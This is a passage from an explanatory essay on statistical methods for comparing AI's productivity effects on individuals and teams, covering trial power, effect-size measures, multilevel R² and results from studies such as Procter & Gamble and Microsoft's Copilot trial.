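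Microsoft's data could in principle show whether people gain more when their teammates also have access. The published results combine developers assigned by team with those assigned individually, and comparing the two groups would keep the company, tool and outcome the same. But the estimated effect of being offered Copilot at Microsoft, given in the paper's appendix, is 3.9 percent, with a standard error of 3.8 points. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of at least 8 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of 22 points or more.

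A more recent trial randomly assigned entire companies to receive advice about AI rather than access to it. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, completed 12 percent more tasks, and were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, and their demand for labour did not change.

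This supports the view that organisations can gain a lot by redesigning their work. It also shows that effects don't always shrink as outcomes get further from the task, since revenue rose by a much larger percentage than completed tasks. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average depends heavily on a few firms. Revenue also varies a great deal between start-ups. Assuming a coefficient of variation of 5, a 90 percent gain would be a d of 0.18 and explain only 0.8 percent of the variance in revenue (calculated).

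Start-ups are small and can reorganise quickly, so the results may not apply to a department in a large company. Because the treatment was information, we can't tell from the trial how much the firms would have produced without any AI.

Several other recent studies come close in one respect and fall short in another:

- *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) followed three established software teams at an IT consulting firm and found a 59.1 percent increase in completed story points, the units in which such teams estimate the size of a job. The study did not randomise access, and three teams are too few to separate the effect of AI from other changes.
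- Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer. All of them had the same AI tool, and only the guidance on how to work with it varied, so the experiment can't measure the effect of having AI.
- HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast, describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams, in which AI customised with the firm's own knowledge raised productivity. Even if the experiment assigned whole teams, 21 in each group would be enough to detect only a d of about 0.9 (calculated).
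- *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports large randomised trials at an online retailer. They measure sales, but they randomised the retailer's users and products, not its staff.

He and colleagues' software company did give AI to everyone for a long period, but it had no comparison group without access.

A trial registered in 2026, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, addresses another problem with shared work. When a customer speaks to several employees, some with AI and some without, it is impossible to tell whose tools affected the outcome. The trial therefore assigns customers along with employees, so that all the employees a customer speaks to are in the same group. It has not yet reported results.

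### How large a decisive trial would have to be

The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With two equal groups and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number of people or teams needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target. Testing whether AI helps individuals and teams differently takes four groups, and each adds its own sampling error. The number needed in each group is then 31.4 divided by the square of the difference between the two effects.

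The table applies these formulas to the Procter & Gamble estimates (all sample sizes are calculated):

| Question | Size of effect | Needed in each group | Total number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help individuals? | 0.373 | 113 individuals | about 230 |
| Does AI help pairs? | 0.147 | about 730 pairs | about 2,900 |
| Does AI help individuals more than pairs? | 0.226 | about 600 individuals or pairs, in each of four groups | about 3,700 |

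The Procter & Gamble experiment had between 115 and 155 individuals or pairs in each group. That was enough to detect the effect on individuals, but gave only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.226 between individuals and pairs (calculated). If the true difference is half as large, a trial would need four times as many people as the table shows. Showing that the effects are practically equal is harder still, because estimating the difference to within 0.1 standard deviations either way would require about 1,500 individuals or pairs in each of the four groups.

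Companies could reduce these sample sizes by measuring output before the trial as well as during it. If earlier output correlates at r with later output, adjusting for it cuts the required sample by a fraction equal to r². A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the sample, while the correlation of 0.41 between the two grades of Noy and Zhang's writers would cut it by only 17 percent.

A longer trial also helps when output is irregular. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the Copilot trial, with a standard deviation of 1.49, partly because many weeks had none. In a single week, a 26 percent gain would therefore equal only 0.15 standard deviations (d = 0.15) and explain about 0.6 percent of the variance (calculated). Averaging each developer's output over several months would remove much of the week-to-week noise and make the same gain easier to detect.

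Trials may need smaller samples than the table lists when a team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, because averaging over members also reduces noise. If AI raises each person's output by 0.3 standard deviations and teammates' outputs have a correlation of 0.2, a trial would need only about 63 teams of five in each group (calculated).

A trial with the right four groups is already under way. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) describes a registered plan to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork and assign them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Independent experts will rate the results, and the researchers will record how often people consult their partner and a supervisor. These records could show whether people with AI consult each other less, as expected under the substitution view.

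The trial is much too small to show whether AI improves individuals' work more than pairs' work, though that isn't its main purpose. With about 55 individuals or pairs in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.76 standard deviations, more than three times the difference found at Procter & Gamble (calculated). Each freelancer also does only one project, so the trial can't show how established teams would adapt over several months.

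A longer trial would have to keep some teams without AI, which is increasingly difficult. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the comparison group asked for access, and many of METR's developers later refused to work without AI. A company could instead introduce a new tool team by team in random order, as the manufacturer did, but with months rather than six weeks between the first and last teams. If the teams already used older tools, the trial would measure only what the new one adds.

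## How to compare effect sizes across studies

Until someone runs a trial that large, most comparisons between individuals and teams will have to use results from separate studies. Two results are comparable only if the studies match in outcome, unit, comparison condition, exposure to AI and time horizon, so it helps to check these before looking at either effect size.

### Five things to match

Studies of AI and productivity measure so many different outcomes that two studies may have none in common. The kind of outcome may also affect the size of the gain. Holding other features of the studies constant, Coupé and Wu found an average gain of 22.5 percent for measures of quantity, such as speed, and 8.0 percent for measures of quality. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, comparing individuals' speed with teams' quality would show a gap even if AI helped individuals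 and teams equally.

The *unit* is easy to mistake. A software release is often a team's work, but Demirer and colleagues count releases per developer, so their figure isn't a team effect. It also matters whether researchers average individual percentages, as Demirer and colleagues do, or measure the gain in total output. They give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises only from 101 to 112, or 11 percent. (The paper's footnote puts this at 5 percent, because it divides the average increase by the two developers' total output instead of their average.)

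Using the wrong comparison group can reverse a conclusion. The main table in *The Cybernetic Teammate* compares every group with people who worked alone without AI, so AI seems to have helped pairs (0.392) slightly more than individuals (0.373). Compared with pairs without AI, pairs with AI gained only 0.147.

*Exposure* can differ even between people with the same access. According to *Generative AI in Action*, the lowest-performing fifth of Alibaba's customer-service agents followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the highest-performing fifth. The larger gains among weaker agents may therefore partly reflect heavier use. The term "with AI" is even vaguer for teams. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it covers both teams that shared one ChatGPT account and teams with an account for every member.

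The *time horizon* matters because people learn, firms reorganise and tools improve. The Procter & Gamble workshops lasted a day, while Demirer and colleagues' main estimates cover the period from 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Best use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units, such as hours or tasks | Decisions | The same units in both studies |
| Log ratio of means | Counts of output, and times | A true zero, and averages well above it |
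| Standardised difference (d or g) | Rating scales | The standard deviation within groups |
| R² | Prediction within one population | A similar spread of output and share of AI users |

A manager deciding whether to pay for a tool needs the effect size in raw units. An extra 0.30 problems resolved per hour comes to about 1,050 a week for 100 support agents who each work 35 hours (calculated). The manager can weigh that against the price of the tool, but can't do that with d or R².

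The *log ratio of means* is the natural logarithm of the average with AI divided by the average without it:

log ratio = ln(average with AI / average without AI)

A 15 percent gain in output is a log ratio of ln(1.15), or 0.14. Unlike percentages, log ratios are symmetrical. Doubling output gives 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, whereas the percentages are +100 and −50. The symmetry also makes it easier to compare studies of time with studies of output, because only the sign changes. The writers in Noy and Zhang's study took 40 percent less time per task, a log ratio of −0.51. At that pace they would finish 67 percent more tasks per hour, a log ratio of +0.51.

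Ecologists often use this measure. *The meta-analysis of response ratios in experimental ecology* (1999) worked out how much the log ratio varies by chance, and applied it to experiments on how extra carbon dioxide affects plant growth. With independent groups, the standard error is roughly

√(CV₁²/n₁ + CV₀²/n₀)

where CV is the coefficient of variation and n the number of people, with AI (1) and without it (0). With 100 people in each group, the standard error is 0.01 if the coefficient of variation is 0.10, as for the BCG consultants' quality scores, and 0.42 if it is 3, as in the abandoned Accenture trial (both calculated). A wide spread of output therefore makes the log ratio less certain but doesn't make it smaller, whereas it does make d smaller.

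*Bias and correction for the log response ratio in ecological meta-analysis* found in simulations that the log ratio is biased in small samples, and that estimates of its variance can be wrong when the quantities it compares are near zero. The developers in the abandoned Accenture trial averaged 0.08 pull requests, so a log ratio for them would need care. The log ratio also makes little sense for ratings, which have no true zero, so d is the better choice for them.

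The choice of measure can change what a review concludes. Coupé and Wu analysed the studies in their review both as percentage gains and as partial correlations calculated from t statistics. The average gain was 17 percent. The average partial correlation was about 0.1, which means that AI explained about 1 percent (0.1 squared) of the variance left after any controls. Only on the correlation scale did experiments find stronger effects than quasi-experiments, which use events such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT in place of random assignment.

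Part of the reason may be that the correlations cover more estimates (1,934 compared with 1,161). Experiments also tend to give AI to about half of the participants and set everyone similar tasks, which raises the correlation without changing the percentage gain. Rights and Sterba (2019) point out in *Quantifying Explained Variance in Multilevel Models* that R² is comparable across studies with similar designs.

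### A worked comparison

Individual support agents seem to have gained about four times as much from AI as pairs of product developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 15 percent gain for agents, while the percentages published for Procter & Gamble imply a gain of about 3.7 percent for pairs.

However, the agents' outcome is a count of problems resolved per hour, while the pairs' outcome is a quality rating from 1 to 10. A percentage gain in a rating depends on where the scale starts. If pairs without AI averaged 5 points, a 3.7 percent gain would be 0.185 points. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead, the same proposals would average 4 points, and the same 0.185 points would be a gain of 4.6 percent.

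The comparison therefore has to switch to d, which is about 0.15 for pairs. We can't calculate d for the agents, or make a strict comparison, because the published figures don't include the standard deviation of problems resolved per hour.

The study does give a standard deviation for minutes per chat, which yields a substitute d of about 0.16, almost the same as for pairs. But shorter chats aren't the same thing as better proposals, so these two studies don't support a claim that individuals gained four times as much as teams, or that both gained equally.

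Finding the missing number wouldn't be enough, because the studies differ in other ways:

| | Support agents | Product-development pairs | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Problems resolved per hour | Rated quality | No |
| Unit | One agent in one month | One pair's proposal | No |
| Comparison | Agents without the assistant | Pairs without AI | Yes |
| Exposure | Followed 38% of suggestions | Many kept over three quarters of the AI's sentences, and some kept none | Unclear |
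| Time horizon | Months | One day | No |

The results also can't be converted to a common unit, whether individuals or teams. If the agents' d were 0.16, the formula for team averages would give a d between 0.16 and 0.36 for the average output of a five-person team, depending on how strongly teammates' outputs correlate, which the study doesn't report. The pairs' result can't be converted to individuals because partners wrote their proposal together and weren't scored separately.

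The company can therefore conclude that AI raised agents' output by about 15 percent over several months. AI probably also improved the quality of pairs' work in one day, but that effect could have been zero. The results don't show whether one group gained more than the other.

### What a study should report

Researchers could prevent many of these dead ends by publishing a few more figures:

- *The average and standard deviation without AI.* Coupé and Wu couldn't calculate a percentage gain for 4 of their 45 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues left out experiments that gave too little information to work out the standard deviation. Demirer and colleagues' summary table is a good model. Besides the average and standard deviation of weekly commits, it gives the 5th and 95th percentiles (0 and 65), which show how uneven the data are.
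- *The share of people who had AI, and how much they used it.* Instructions are a poor guide to use. At Procter & Gamble, only 38 percent of participants with AI used the prompts that the researchers recommended, and the others did equally well.
- *The size of each team, and how many members had AI.*
- *The intra-team correlation.* Readers need it to convert effects between individuals and teams, and to plan the size of a new trial.
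- *Clustered standard errors*, which allow for the resemblance between members of a team or repeated measurements of one person. Shaw, Rights and colleagues (2022), in *r2mlm*, warn that ignoring this resemblance makes standard errors too small and false positives more common. If researchers assign AI to whole teams of five with an intra-team correlation of 0.2, the correct standard error is about a third larger than the naive one (calculated).
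- *A confidence interval for every effect*, including the difference between individuals and teams if the study covers both.

### Splitting variance within and between teams

A study that measures each member of many teams can separate the two levels with a *multilevel model*, a regression for data that come in groups. In its simplest form,

output = overall average + effect of AI + team difference + individual difference

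All members of a team share the team difference, whose variance is the variance *between* teams. The individual difference is how far a person is from the rest of the team, and its variance is the variance *within* teams. The intra-team correlation is the variance between teams divided by the sum of the two variances.

The between-team R² is the share of the variance in output between teams that AI explains. The within-team R² is the share it explains of the variance within teams, and the total R² is the share it explains of all the variance. Who gets AI limits which differences it can explain. Having AI can't explain differences between teammates if each team gives it to everyone or to no one, and it can't explain differences between teams if exactly half of every team has it.

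Suppose causes other than AI produce a variance in output of 20 between teams of six and 80 within them, so the intra-team correlation is 0.2. AI adds 4 tasks to the output of each person who has it, and half of all workers have it. AI therefore adds 4 to the variance (0.5 × 0.5 × 4²).

| | Half of the teams have AI | Half of each team has AI |
|---|---|---|
| R² between teams | 4/24 = 16.7% | 0 |
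| R² within teams | 0 | 4/84 = 4.8% |
| Total R² | 4/104 = 3.8% | 4/104 = 3.8% |

AI helps each user by the same 4 tasks throughout, yet a paper could correctly report an R² of 16.7, 4.8 or 3.8 percent.

If half of the teams have AI, an ordinary regression on team averages would show AI explaining 10.7 percent of the variance (calculated) rather than 16.7 percent. The figure is lower because individual luck doesn't cancel out completely in a team of six, so the averages vary more than the underlying team differences do. The variance of a group's average is the variance between groups plus the variance within them divided by group size, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical software R.

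Some older methods can produce a negative R², because they measure how much the estimated variance between teams shrinks when AI is added to the model, and that variance can instead grow. If half of each team has AI, adding AI to the model lowers the estimated variance within teams. Individual luck then accounts for less of the spread in team averages, and differences between the teams themselves account for more. In the example, the estimated variance between teams rises from 19.2 to 20, which gives an R² of −4 percent (calculated). Rights and Sterba's measures can't be negative, because they divide up the variance implied by a single model. The free software that Shaw and colleagues describe calculates all of these measures.

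Readers should also check whether a published R² counts differences between teams as explained variation. Some researchers count them, which would raise the total in the example from 3.8 to 23 percent when half of the teams have AI (calculated). Most of that 23 percent reflects differences between teams that are unrelated to AI.

Variation in counts such as pull requests is harder to split, because people with higher averages usually vary more by chance. The split depends on the expected count, as the formulas in *Variance partitioning in multilevel models for count data* (2019) imply. In the simplest model of counts, the chance variance equals the average. Suppose members average 2 pull requests a week and the coefficient of variation between teams is about 0.32. The intra-team correlation then works out to 0.17, and it would rise to 0.29 if AI doubled everyone's output, even though the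 relative differences between teams hadn't changed.

### When a small R² goes with a large benefit

The psychologist Robert Abelson once argued with a colleague about how much luck matters in sport. To find out, Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variance in a single attempt to hit a baseball comes from differences in skill between major-league players. Players succeed in about 27 percent of attempts on average, and the standard deviation between players is about 2.5 percentage points. An outcome that is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss has a variance of 0.27 × 0.73, so

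R² = 0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) = 0.3%

Abelson asked psychologists at Yale how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single at-bat is explained by batting skill, and the median of their 61 answers was 25 percent. Even comparing a very good batter, who gets a hit 32 percent of the time, with a poor one, who does so 22 percent of the time, gives an R² of only 1.3 percent, although the better batter gets about 45 percent more hits in the same number of at-bats.

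Skill matters in baseball because its effects add up. Over a season of 500 attempts, much of the luck cancels out, and skill would explain about 61 percent of the variance in players' success rates (calculated from Abelson's figures). The same reasoning applies to repetitive work. If AI helps a support agent resolve 0.3 more problems an hour, that adds up to about 500 more over a year of 1,700 hours, even if AI explains little of the variation in any one month. Abelson limits the argument to effects that accumulate.

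James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, thought the paradox had more to do with yes-or-no outcomes. In a 1986 draft reply, he argued that single attempts are inherently unpredictable, so however well someone knows a batter's skill, they can't say much about whether the next attempt will succeed.

The Procter & Gamble data include an outcome of this kind, whether a proposal reached the top tenth. Pairs with AI were more than twice as likely to get there as individuals without it, but the four conditions explain only 0.8 percent of the variance (adjusted R²). Even so, the researchers suggest that a modest increase in the chance of finding a major product could add hundreds of millions of dollars in expected revenue, although they couldn't observe which proposals the company developed.

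The *probability of superiority* also makes a small effect easier to judge. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI user does better than a randomly chosen non-user. If output follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, this probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no effect it is 50 percent. At Procter & Gamble it is about 60 percent for individuals (d = 0.373) and 54 percent for pairs (d = 0.147), with a 95 percent interval for pairs of about 47 to 61 percent (all calculated).

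The probability that an AI user finishes more tasks than a non-user doesn't measure the share of people AI helps. Among the ten invented workers who finish between 5 and 38 tasks a week, AI adds 3 tasks to every user's week, but the user finishes more tasks than the non-user in only 15 of the 25 possible pairings, or 60 percent.

A low R² means that AI use is a poor predictor of any one team's result. AI explains about 0.5 percent of the variance in the pairs' quality scores, so knowing whether a pair had AI reduces the typical prediction error by only about a quarter of 1 percent. About 95 percent of pairs with AI would score between 1.8 standard deviations below and 2.1 above the average pair without it (both calculated). If a manager gave AI to one pair and compared its next proposal with that of a pair without AI, the pair with AI would do worse about 46 percent of the time, even if the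 tool's true effect matched the experiment's estimate.
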